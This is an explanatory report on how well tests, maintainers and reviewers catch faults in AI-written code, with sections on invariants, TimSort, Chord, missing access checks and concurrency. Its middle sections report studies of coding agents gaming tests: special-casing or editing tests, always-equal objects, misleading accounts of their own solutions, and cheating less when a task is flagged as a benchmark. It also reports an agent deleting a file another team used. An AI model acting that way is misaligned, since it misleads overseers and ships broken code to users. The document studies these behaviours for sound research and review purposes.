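The newer models wrote far fewer faulty changes, and a passing change from them was somewhat more likely to be right. But the tests caught 92% of GPT-4o's faulty changes and only 61% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A likely reason is that better models have stopped making the crude mistakes that almost any test would reveal, so the faults they still make are disproportionately the kind that tests miss. (Over-strict original tests would distort these figures, since some of the changes counted as faulty would really be correct.)

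The software around the model also seems to matter. The stronger tests rejected 25% of passing changes from GPT-5 in the simple agent and 15% from GPT-5 in OpenHands, a fuller agent. No single rate therefore applies to all AI-written changes, or even to all changes from one model.

### What maintainers would merge

Extra tests only check whether a change behaves correctly on more inputs. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, can also judge whether the change solves the right problem and belongs in the program. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and the researchers asked them to review as they normally would.

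The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this, the researchers divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

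The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. It is also based on 47 reviews, so the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and a common one was code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A change rejected for that reason may still work perfectly. This report counts a passing change as wrong only if it was rejected for failing to solve the issue or for breaking other code, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing changes were wrong.

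The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what the issue asked. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now had poor code quality as their only problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

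The researchers warn against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would usually revise after the first review. Better instructions might prevent many of the style complaints. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, may have recognised some of the human fixes, and came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

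Acceptance by maintainers may also have been improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When the researchers kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The remaining 31 AI-written changes, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for one of these issues. This suggests that over-strict tests are less of a problem in SWE-bench Verified than in SWE-Bench Pro, although 27 issues is a small sample and OpenAI reports design flaws in both benchmarks.

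### When the tests become the target

In an ordinary project, the agent can usually read the tests and often edit them. The tests then no longer work as a sample of everything the code should do, because the agent can write code that handles the tested cases and little else.

To see how often agents do so, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests so that they contradicted the task description. No correct program can pass such a test, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers, and the altered test insists that 7 isn't one:

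```python
assert not is_prime(7)    # altered test

def is_prime(x):
    if x == 7:
        return False      # added only to pass the test
    ...
```

The function `wrong` in the previous section was a theoretical example, but agents actually write code like it. Anyone who reads the change can see the special case, so the agent isn't necessarily hiding anything, but it hasn't made an honest mistake about what the code should do either.

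The agents had full access to the tests and up to ten attempts. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected value and 54% of the time on tasks where two tests contradicted each other. It cheated 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles with one altered value.

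Besides special cases, some agents edited the tests. Others returned an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or counted how often a test had called a function and changed the function's output based on the count. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which a reviewer can spot by looking at the changed test files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, which take more careful reading to find.

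Zhong and colleagues then varied the working conditions, using tasks with contradictory tests:

| Condition | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

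The option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents also did worse on ordinary, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks and blocked the crudest form of cheating, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. Across all models, repeated attempts raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

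These rates apply only to tasks that no honest change can pass, so they don't directly measure the share of ordinary changes that contain a cheat. If, hypothetically, one task in a hundred were like this, even a 76% rate would affect fewer than one change in a hundred. But the same situation does arise in real projects, when an over-strict test rejects an agent's correct change.

Newer models cheat less in some experiments. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model from spring 2026, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the model was told not to cheat. The rates for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

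In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (November 2026) tested more recent models on similar problems. Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The instructions prohibited cheating throughout. This is a concern for code review because the added sentence fairly describes how many projects work.

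Examples had an even larger effect. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

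These figures cover more than gaming tests. In one run Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Estimates like this can distinguish models that seldom cheat from models that cheat about half the time, but they are too imprecise to rank the models near the top.

A low cheating rate in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases and had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated in about 30% of runs on an unfinished benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10%. In one scenario, however, Fable 5.2's rate was 34% normally and 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its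 predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, its measured rates will be lower than its rate in everyday work.

The post is based on a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly marked several of the runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's account of its own solutions sounded honest. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the account by enough to change what the solution did.

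## When checking an invariant in one place says something about the whole program

A reviewer can sometimes show that a condition holds in every run, not just the tested ones, by reading the code one function at a time. Program proofs work this way. But this works only if the reviewer checks all the code that could break the condition, and a spot-check skips some of it.

### From one function to every run

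Here is an invented function from a cinema's booking system:

```python
def book(show, n):
    if show.booked + n > show.seats:
        return False               # not enough seats left
    show.booked += n
    return True
```

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a notation for what a piece of code achieves, now known as a *Hoare triple*. For this function, one such triple is

{booked ≤ seats} book(show, n) {booked ≤ seats}

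It means if the condition on the left (the *precondition*) is true before the code runs, and the code finishes, the condition on the right (the *postcondition*) is true afterwards. A reader can confirm this from the five lines above.

The triple promises nothing about a show that is already overbooked. If other code has sold 180 tickets for a room with 150 seats, `book` will refuse further customers, but 30 people still have no seat. To conclude that no show is ever overbooked, a reviewer needs three things:

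- **Start:** the condition is true when the program creates a show.
- **Preservation:** every operation that can change the data leaves the condition true if it was true before.
- **Consequence:** the condition implies the property that the reviewer cares about.

If a condition is true at the start and every operation preserves it, it is true after the first operation, therefore after the second, and so on for any number of operations in any order. The standard term for such a condition is *inductive invariant*, which Zave (2016) uses in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*.

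Every operation has to preserve the invariant. If one of forty doesn't, proofs about the other thirty-nine don't guarantee that the invariant holds once that operation runs. Suppose the system also has a function that moves a show to another room and updates `seats`. Moving a show to a smaller room can make the invariant false. The triple for `book` then no longer applies, because its precondition is false. Someone searching for code that changes the number of bookings won't find this function, because it never touches `booked`.

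Reviewers can also easily overlook whether an invariant implies the property they care about. In the payment example, "no balance falls below zero" was a valid invariant, but it did not imply "each order leads to exactly one charge".

Sometimes a property is true in every run but is not inductive. Take a counter that starts at 0 and whose only operation adds 2. It never reaches 7, but "the counter is not 7" fails the preservation test, because adding 2 to 5 gives 7. The reviewer has to find a stronger condition, here "the counter is even", which is true at the start, stays true after every addition and rules out 7. In real systems, finding such a condition can be the hardest part of the proof.

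### Code that cannot touch the data

To check a condition about seats, a reviewer can skip any code that cannot change the data the condition mentions. The requirement that the skipped code leave this data unchanged is called the *frame condition*, and it lets a proof about a few functions extend to a program with thousands.

Programming languages can enforce part of it. In Java, code outside a class normally cannot assign to a field marked `private`. But if the class has a method that returns a private array instead of a copy, the caller can change the array's contents:

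```java
private int[] booked;
int[] getBooked() { return booked; }    // the caller can now edit it
```

Python doesn't stop code outside a class from changing its private attributes, and if the bookings are in a database, any script with write access can change them. Reading every function in the file is therefore enough to check the invariant only if nothing outside the file can write to the data.

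Once a team has checked every operation, the reviewer of a later change usually has to check only the edited operations and any new code that can write to the data. For example, if an agent adds a small `set_booked` command for administrators, the reviewer has to check that the command preserves the invariant, even though the old operations are unchanged. If an edited function no longer does what its callers relied on, the reviewer must also recheck those callers, even if their own code is unchanged.

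### What a spot-check loses

Suppose 40 places in a program can modify the data, b of them break the invariant, and a reviewer checks k places chosen at random. The probability of missing every bad place is

P(miss) = C(40 − b, k) / C(40, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 8 places checked and one bad place, this is 32/40, or 80%. With three bad places, it is (32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38), or 50%.

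| Bad places among 40 | 8 checked | 20 checked | 30 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| 5 | 31% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A clean sample is decent evidence that the program doesn't have many bad places, but the proof requires that it have none. Sampling is most likely to miss a bad place when there is only one. For a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would have to check 38 of the 40 places.

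The table's figures also depend on the reviewer recognising a bad place on reading it. If the reviewer recognises it only half the time, the chance of missing a single bad place with 8 checked rises from 80% to 90%. Reviewers also don't choose places at random, and one who picks those that look risky will do better than the table's figures if faults tend to look risky, and worse if the faulty code looks routine. In the next example, the faulty code had a comment that the invariant was in place.

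### TimSort

TimSort is a sorting method that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002 and that Java later adopted. It divides a list into *runs*, which are stretches already in order, and merges them until only one is left. While it works, it keeps the lengths of the waiting runs on a stack, with the newest run on top. Two rules are supposed to hold for the stack, written here from oldest to newest:

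1. Each run is longer than the next two together.
2. Each run is longer than the next one.

The rules keep the stack short. In Java, a run has at least 16 elements, except possibly the last. Under the rules, the shortest possible lengths below the newest run are 16, 17, 34, 52 and so on, where each length from 34 on is one more than the sum of the two before it. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* that these lengths grow fast enough for 39 places on the stack to hold the runs of the longest array Java allows. Java reserved 40 and had no way to add more during a sort.

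So the rules had two of the three things a proof needs: they hold for an empty stack, and they imply that the stack fits. The function `mergeCollapse` was supposed to provide the third. A newly added run can break the rules, and after each addition this function merges runs near the top until the rules hold again. In Python, the original logic looks like this:

```python
def merge_collapse(runs):               # runs[-1] is the newest length
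    while len(runs) > 1:
        if len(runs) > 2 and runs[-3] <= runs[-2] + runs[-1]:
            if runs[-3] < runs[-1]:
                merge(runs, -3)         # third-newest with second-newest
            else:
                merge(runs, -2)         # the two newest
        elif runs[-2] <= runs[-1]:
            merge(runs, -2)
        else:
            break                       # the rules hold again
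```

The loop looks only at the three newest runs. That seems reasonable, since the older ones satisfied the rules before and the function hasn't touched them. De Gouw and colleagues give a stack for which it fails:

| Moment | Stack | What the function finds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new run | 120, 80, 25, 20 | Both rules hold everywhere |
| After adding a run of 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 is less than 20 + 30 and less than 30, so it merges 25 with 20 |
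| After the merge | 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30, so it stops |

But 120 is not greater than 80 + 45. The function only changed the 25 to 45, but the rule for 120 depends on that number too.

This violation does no harm by itself. The 275 elements still come out in the right order, so a test that checks the output passes. But when an input causes many violations, the run lengths grow more slowly than the rules require. More runs then fit into the array, and the stack can run out of room for them, in which case Java stops the sort with an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`.

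A user reported such a crash to OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, in *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*. The report identified the broken rule and the missing check. According to the report, an accidental crash was very unlikely, but an attacker could cause one to disable a service. The proposed fixes were to check one more run or to reserve a larger stack, though the report noted that it would not be easy to prove how large a stack would suffice.

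The developers enlarged the stack from 19 places to 24 for arrays of 1,542 to 119,150 elements. In the review thread *Please review fix for 8011944*, Bateman (2013) wrote that the larger size "looks right" and asked whether other cases might cause problems. The arrays for which Java still reserved 40 places included such cases.

### A proof that would not go through

De Gouw's team was not looking for this fault. De Gouw and de Boer (2015), in *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python*, recall that they had proved two simpler sorting programs correct and wanted a harder challenge. They used KeY, a tool that helps people prove statements about Java programs. For each function m, they had to prove a triple of this form:

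{precondition and invariant} m {postcondition and invariant}

The team also had to prove that m finishes without an exception. When one function calls another, KeY uses the called function's stated conditions instead of its code, so they could work on one function at a time.

The proof of `mergeCollapse` got stuck. At the point where the loop stops, KeY could assume that rule 1 held for the third-newest run and for every run older than the fourth-newest. It had to derive the rule for the fourth-newest run, and nothing in the code implied it. The failed step showed which run the loop forgot to check. The team then constructed inputs that exploited the gap:

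| Array length | Stack places needed by the constructed input | Places Java reserved after the 2013 repair |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 24 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

OpenJDK's report *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays* offered the same two kinds of repair as the earlier report: reserve 49 places, or check the fourth-newest run as well.

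The extra check makes the local reasoning valid. A merge changes one of the two newest lengths on the resulting stack. Rule 1 for a run involves only that run and the next two newer ones, so the change can affect the fourth-newest run but none older than that. All runs below the top four therefore satisfy the rules throughout the loop, and by the time the loop stops, it has checked the top four as well. On the example stack, the repaired function detects that 120 is too short and keeps merging until a single run of 275 remains.

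The frame condition also reduced the team's work. The two functions that merge the actual elements, `mergeLo` and `mergeHi`, have tangled control flow and took about two thirds of all the proof steps. But neither can change the stack of lengths, so the team could establish the invariant before proving anything else about them. They still had to check the function that adds a run to the stack, although it has only three statements.

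The finished proof establishes that the repaired Java program always finishes without an exception, but not that its output is sorted. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) later proved, with a different tool, that the repaired `mergeCollapse` restores the rules in a C version.

### The repair that was still wrong

Python, Android and the search library Lucene all repaired the invariant. OpenJDK chose the larger stack again. In the review thread, *8072909* (Priima, 2015), another developer asked how anyone knew that a stack of 49 was big enough. Priima replied that the paper mentioned 49 and that a test on an array of 2,147,483,644 elements had passed. Two weeks later, he explained that a larger stack almost certainly wouldn't slow Java down, whereas changing `mergeCollapse` might.

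The number 49 was also wrong. It came from a pen-and-paper argument, which KeY had not checked, that two neighbouring runs on the stack can never both violate the rules. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found a mistake in that argument and a counterexample. If runs of lengths 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 arrive in this order, the original function ends with the stack

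109, 83, 56, 28, 27

Here 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28. An input built using such double violations needed 50 places and crashed Java's sort.

Auger and colleagues count three consecutive mistakes about the height of the stack in Java. They calculated that the unrepaired method needs at most 86 places, but the proof is long and technical. For the repaired method, the proof that older runs keep satisfying rule 1 takes a few lines. After they reported the crash in OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, the developers added the missing check in 2018, five years after the first reviewer had asked about other cases. Each enlargement of the stack had prevented the crash that prompted it, but without the invariant nobody had a simple reason to believe that it would prevent later ones.

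### Chord

TimSort had the right invariant, but one operation failed to preserve it. Chord is a 2001 protocol for sharing data among many computers without a central server, and its designers had not found the right invariant.

The members of a Chord network are computers arranged in a ring by numerical identifier. Each member keeps a *successor list* of the next few members, so that it can skip any that have failed. Members can join, leave or fail at any time, and each repairs its own list by asking others for theirs. The network is correct if, once joins and failures stop, these repairs eventually make every member reachable from every other.

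The original papers on the Chord protocol claimed "provable correctness", and a companion paper listed seven invariants. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, Zave (2012) described the protocol in Alloy, a language whose analysis tool searches small cases for counterexamples. Zave found that no published version was correct under its own assumptions, and that none of the seven claimed invariants always held. Critics replied that the flaws were either obvious to anyone implementing Chord or very unlikely to matter. Zave answered that some published implementations still contained them.

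One problem was that Chord began with a single member, so the first members to join had to fill their successor lists with copies of the same entry. In Zave's example, members 62 and 37 each list member 48 twice. If 48 fails, neither has a record of the other, and no later repair can reconnect them.

Finding a condition that every operation preserves also took a long time. One candidate combined six sensible requirements, including that there is exactly one ring, that its members are in order, and that every successor list is ordered and has no duplicates. Zave found a network that meets all six but is put out of order by a single failure. In this network, member 52's successor list contains 3 and then 45. Member 45 is not yet part of the ring and points to 20. When 3 fails, 52 uses its second entry, so the ring now goes from 52 to 45 and then to 20, skipping back and forth past other members.

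The invariant that finally worked requires every successor list to contain at least one live member, and the network to have at least r + 1 members that no list skips over, where r is the length of the lists. Typically r is between 2 and 5, so three to six such members can be enough to protect a network of millions. *It Takes a Village* (2025) notes that the properties Chord's designers claimed do not resemble this invariant. A reviewer who checked each operation against those properties would have been checking the wrong properties.

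No single member can check the real invariant either, since it concerns the whole network. Zave therefore recommends that each member monitor two of the invariant's consequences by checking that its own list is in order and contains no duplicates. *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015) advises developers to monitor the whole network until the ring has grown to a safe size, and only then to use these local checks alone. A failed local check shows that something is wrong, but the global invariant may be broken even when the local checks pass.

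### Whether anything ever happens

An invariant rules out bad states but doesn't guarantee that the program makes progress. A version of `book` that always returned `False` would never overbook a show, and a program stuck in an endless loop can preserve every invariant that held when it entered the loop. The basic Hoare triple doesn't rule out such a loop, because it only describes what is true if the code finishes.

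Proofs that something eventually happens usually rely on a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. The loop in `mergeCollapse` must end because each pass either exits the loop or merges two runs, which shortens the stack by one.

For a network, the argument is harder and needs assumptions about its environment. If members fail faster than others can repair their lists, Chord may never recover, so Zave assumes that failures are infrequent enough for every member to keep at least one live successor. It is also easy to assume progress that isn't there. An earlier analysis of Chord's performance assumed that every operation of a certain kind moved the network closer to its goal by a particular measure, which Zave notes is easily seen to be false.

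### Operations that run at the same time

So far, each operation has finished before the next one began. If two customers request the last seat at the same moment, both calls to `book` can make the comparison before either adds its booking. Both calls then return `True`, and the cinema sells the same seat twice. The triple for `book` is still correct for a call that runs alone.

In the 1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries extended Hoare's method to concurrent programs. The prover shows that each process is correct on its own, then checks that no step of one process can invalidate a condition that another's proof depends on. *Rely-guarantee reasoning*, which Cliff Jones developed in the early 1980s, makes this check possible without comparing every pair of steps. Each operation gets two more conditions. The *rely* describes what other code may do to the shared data while the operation runs,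 and the *guarantee* describes what the operation itself may do to that data. Each operation's guarantee must satisfy the rely of every operation that can run alongside it.

`book` relies on other code not to increase `booked` or reduce `seats` between its comparison and its addition. A cancellation that only lowers `booked` is harmless, but a second call to `book` conflicts with the first because it increases `booked`. A reviewer can find this conflict by reading the code, without reproducing the timing that triggers it. The usual fix is a lock that lets only one call at a time make the comparison and the addition, which works only if the function for changing rooms uses the same lock.

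Zave's version of Chord specifies which steps must be indivisible in this way, which the original papers did not. While a member waits for a reply from another member, it must not answer questions about its own successor list, because it may be about to change that list. This rule prevents other members from acting on outdated information, but it means several members could wait for each other in a circle and never reply. All the successor lists would still be correct in that situation, so Zave had to prove separately that it cannot occur.

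## Errors that tests and local checks both miss

Three passing tests and a correct reading of `debit` both missed the double charge in the payment example. Tests and local checks miss other faults for different reasons, and the reason determines which further check would help. A necessary step may be missing, so no line looks wrong. The change may break code that nobody edited. The fault may involve speed, timing or differences between runs. The program may report success after an error, or it may correctly implement the wrong rule. A fault can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, the payment loop lacks an idempotency key, and it also charges twice only when a response is lost.

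### Something that isn't there

This web code, simplified from an example by Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, shows a customer an invoice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return Invoice.query.filter_by(id=number).first()
```

The second line turns away visitors who haven't logged in. But nothing checks whose invoice it is, so any customer can read other customers' invoices by trying different invoice numbers. If a test logs in as a customer and opens her own invoice, it passes, and a reviewer sees a login check followed by an ordinary query.

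Even a close reading of the function can't show whether an access check is missing. The same code would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices, and safe if another part of the program had already limited the query to the customer's own account. To call the check missing, a reviewer has to know who may see invoices in this application and confirm that no other code enforces that rule.

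Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published vulnerabilities of this general kind from 25 open-source applications. The applications had a median of 220 routes (addresses where they accept requests), and the largest had 999. CodeQL and Semgrep are widely used tools that search code for known dangerous patterns.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 |
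| AI agent searching as it liked | 3 |
| The same AI model, made to go through every route | 19 |

In the last method, agents list the routes. For each route, an agent then writes down what it should guarantee and looks for a request that would break that guarantee. Duarte and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to going route by route, so the free-roaming agent seems to have missed vulnerabilities mainly because of where it looked. However, an AI verifier confirmed only 51% of the route-by-route method's reports, and for two of the 19 vulnerabilities the method also reported the repaired version. The vulnerabilities weren't selected for AI authorship, so they show how hard a missing check is to find, but not how often agents leave one out when writing code.

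In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) collected 170 AI-written patches that passed functional checks but were insecure, and classed 82 of them as omissions. This broad category includes 42 patches in which the agent kept a dangerous call that was already in the code, where a reader could see it, and 26 in which a protection the task required was missing entirely.

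One task involved reading files whose names a user supplied. The planning agent left out the requirement that the user must not reach files outside one folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and a reviewing agent approved the result after checking that it was functionally complete. Each agent worked from what the previous one had written, so none added the missing requirement.

All 1,030 runs in the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, so 170 in 1,030 isn't a general failure rate. The collection contains only patches that got past the reviewing agents, so it can't show how many faults they stopped.

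Newer models may do much better. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) examined 16 outputs from three Claude models released in 2026. A search for four kinds of insecure code raised ten alarms, all false. The researchers then searched the same files with a longer list and found, among other things, a web program that could leave its debugging console open to the internet, which would let a stranger run code on the server. The automatic scorer had passed that file because the setting depended on a condition and never appeared as a plain `true`. Sixteen outputs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows how much a count of missing protections depends on the checklist.

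Failing to edit a place that needed a change is also an omission. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a category for partial fixes, such as correcting a mistake in a program's JSON output but not in its XML output. *SAFEdit* (2026) gives the example of renaming a function without updating the code that calls it. Java's compiler would reject that, but a Python program starts normally and fails only when it reaches the old name, so a test suite that never runs that line passes. The diff doesn't help, because it mainly shows the places that the agent did edit.

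### Code that relied on the old behaviour

Sometimes the change is complete and does what its description promises, but other code needed something that nobody had promised. In this invented example, an agent has made a slow function faster:

```python
# edited by the agent
def open_orders(customer):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND status = 'open'",
        customer)

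# unchanged, in another file
def next_to_ship(customer):
    return open_orders(customer)[0]      # the oldest order
```

The old version of `open_orders` went through the orders from oldest to newest. The new version doesn't sort them, and SQL guarantees no particular row order without an `ORDER BY` clause. A small test database usually returns rows in the order the test added them, so a test of `next_to_ship` still passes. After years of deletions and new indexes, the real database may return any of the customer's open orders first, so the warehouse may ship the wrong one.

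A reviewer who reads `open_orders` sees that it returns the customer's open orders, as its name suggests. The diff doesn't include its caller `next_to_ship`. A search would find that caller, but the reviewer would also have to check whether each caller depends on the sort order, and would only think to do so after noticing that the sort order had changed. If the description of `open_orders` had said "oldest first", that order would have been part of its postcondition, and the reviewer could have seen the fault in the function itself. TimSort had a related weakness, since the size of its stack depended on a rule that another function didn't maintain.

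Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so it depends on old behaviour more than most work. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes a language model that changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving code from one file to another. `break` leaves a loop, while `continue` goes on to its next round, so after an error the program looped forever and the system crashed. In a diff, such a move normally appears as a block deleted from one file and a similar block added to another. A reviewer can find both blocks reasonable without noticing that one word differs.

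The change itself can also assume too much. Bai and colleagues found nine patches whose security depended on how someone would later set up the program. Some assumed that their input came from a safe source, but the task didn't say whether it did. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't tell from reading such a patch whether it was secure.

### Speed

A test that compares only returned values will pass even if a database takes a second to find the right row. A well-known example is an AI-written Rust version of SQLite, a database engine found in most phones and browsers. *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code*, a 2026 post on the KatanaQuant blog, reports that the rewrite compiled, passed its tests and handled SQLite's file format correctly. In the post's benchmark of primary-key lookups in a 100-row table, SQLite took 0.09 ms and the rewrite took 1,815 ms, about 20,000 times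 as long.

SQLite stores a table as a search tree, sorted by a hidden row number called the *rowid*. Many tables declare a column like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE people (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
```

SQLite then treats `id` as another name for the rowid. To find the person with `id = 5`, it goes straight down the tree, which takes about seven comparisons in a table of 100 rows.

The rewrite had a working tree search as well. The fault was in its *query planner*, the part of a database that decides how to find the rows a query asks for. The planner used the tree search only if a query named the rowid, which it tested with a function along these lines:

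```rust
fn is_rowid_ref(column: &str) -> bool {
    column == "rowid" || column == "_rowid_" || column == "oid"
}
```

These are SQLite's three built-in names for the rowid, so a reviewer who compared the function with the documentation might well approve it. But the list doesn't include `id`, which the program had recorded elsewhere as the primary key. The planner didn't check that record, so each lookup read the whole table and compared every row with the requested number.

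The tests passed because the tree search and the full scan return the same answer. Reading the functions one at a time doesn't help much either, since each is correct on its own and the error was a missing connection between them.

The scan explains only a small part of the measured slowdown, because a hundred comparisons instead of seven is a factor of about 14, not 20,000. The post also lists work that the rewrite repeated unnecessarily, such as copying the parsed query and rebuilding its record of the tables. Such work presumably accounts for most of the rest at this size. The scan would matter more in larger tables. With a million rows, it needs a million comparisons per lookup, while the tree needs about 20.

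A milder case comes from Linux. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin presented a patch merged for version 6.15 as an example of what language models do well. A model wrote the whole patch, including the description, and Levin reviewed and tested it. The patch replaced a hand-built hash table (a structure for fast lookup) with the kernel's standard one.

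Readers of the article soon noticed that the new declaration lacked the old one's `__read_mostly` marker, which places rarely changed data in a separate part of memory so that writes to neighbouring data don't slow down reads. The kernel offers a version of the macro used in the new declaration that would have kept the marker. Functional tests couldn't reveal the loss, because the table returns the same entries wherever it is stored.

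The marker was on a deleted line of the diff, so in principle any reviewer could have caught its removal. Levin missed it even though he had written the hash table code that the patch switched to. The maintainer who accepted the patch, posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, missed it because he thought that Levin had written the patch and wouldn't have removed the marker without saying so. If a human had written the patch, a description that didn't mention the removal would have been decent evidence that the marker was still there.

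The harm was slight, if any. Nevets says the table serves only trace output, where speed isn't critical, and another commenter argued that dropping the marker might even be an improvement. But the episode did cause an argument about disclosure. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, found that most developers in the discussion wanted patches to state which tool had written them, partly so that people could later find every patch by a particular tool.

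### Timing

In the previous section's example, each call to `book` was correct by itself, yet two customers both bought the cinema's last seat. This kind of fault is called a *race* because the result depends on which operation reaches the shared data first. Ordinary tests wait for each call to `book` to finish before making the next, so they can't expose the race no matter how many times they run.

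Real use exposes the error only rarely. Say the gap between the comparison and the addition lasts 50 microseconds and customers make ten bookings a second at random moments. About one call in 2,000 then has another call starting inside its gap (10 × 0.00005 = 0.0005). Even then, the overlap causes an overbooking only if too few seats are left for both. A cinema might sell tickets for months before two people turn up for the same seat, and a developer who then tries to reproduce the problem will probably fail.

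### Comparisons between runs

Some faults don't appear in any single run, however long someone watches it. This invented function handles a forgotten password:

```python
def reset_password(email):
    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None:
        return "There is no account with this address."
    send_link(user)
    return "We have sent you a link."
```

Each message is true whenever the function returns it, and a test of each would pass. But the difference between them lets a stranger find out whether someone has an account, which matters a good deal if the site belongs to a clinic or a dating service. Returning the same message in both cases may not be enough, because if sending the link takes 300 ms, a stranger can still tell from the response time whether the account exists.

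The requirement here is called *non-interference*: secret information must not affect what an outsider can observe. In its simplest form, it is a condition on every pair of runs r and s:

if public_input(r) = public_input(s), then public_output(r) = public_output(s)

For the password page, the public input is the email address and the secret is whether that address belongs to a customer. If two runs use the same address but it belongs to a customer in only one of them, the outputs differ. The program therefore violates the condition, even though neither run violates it alone.

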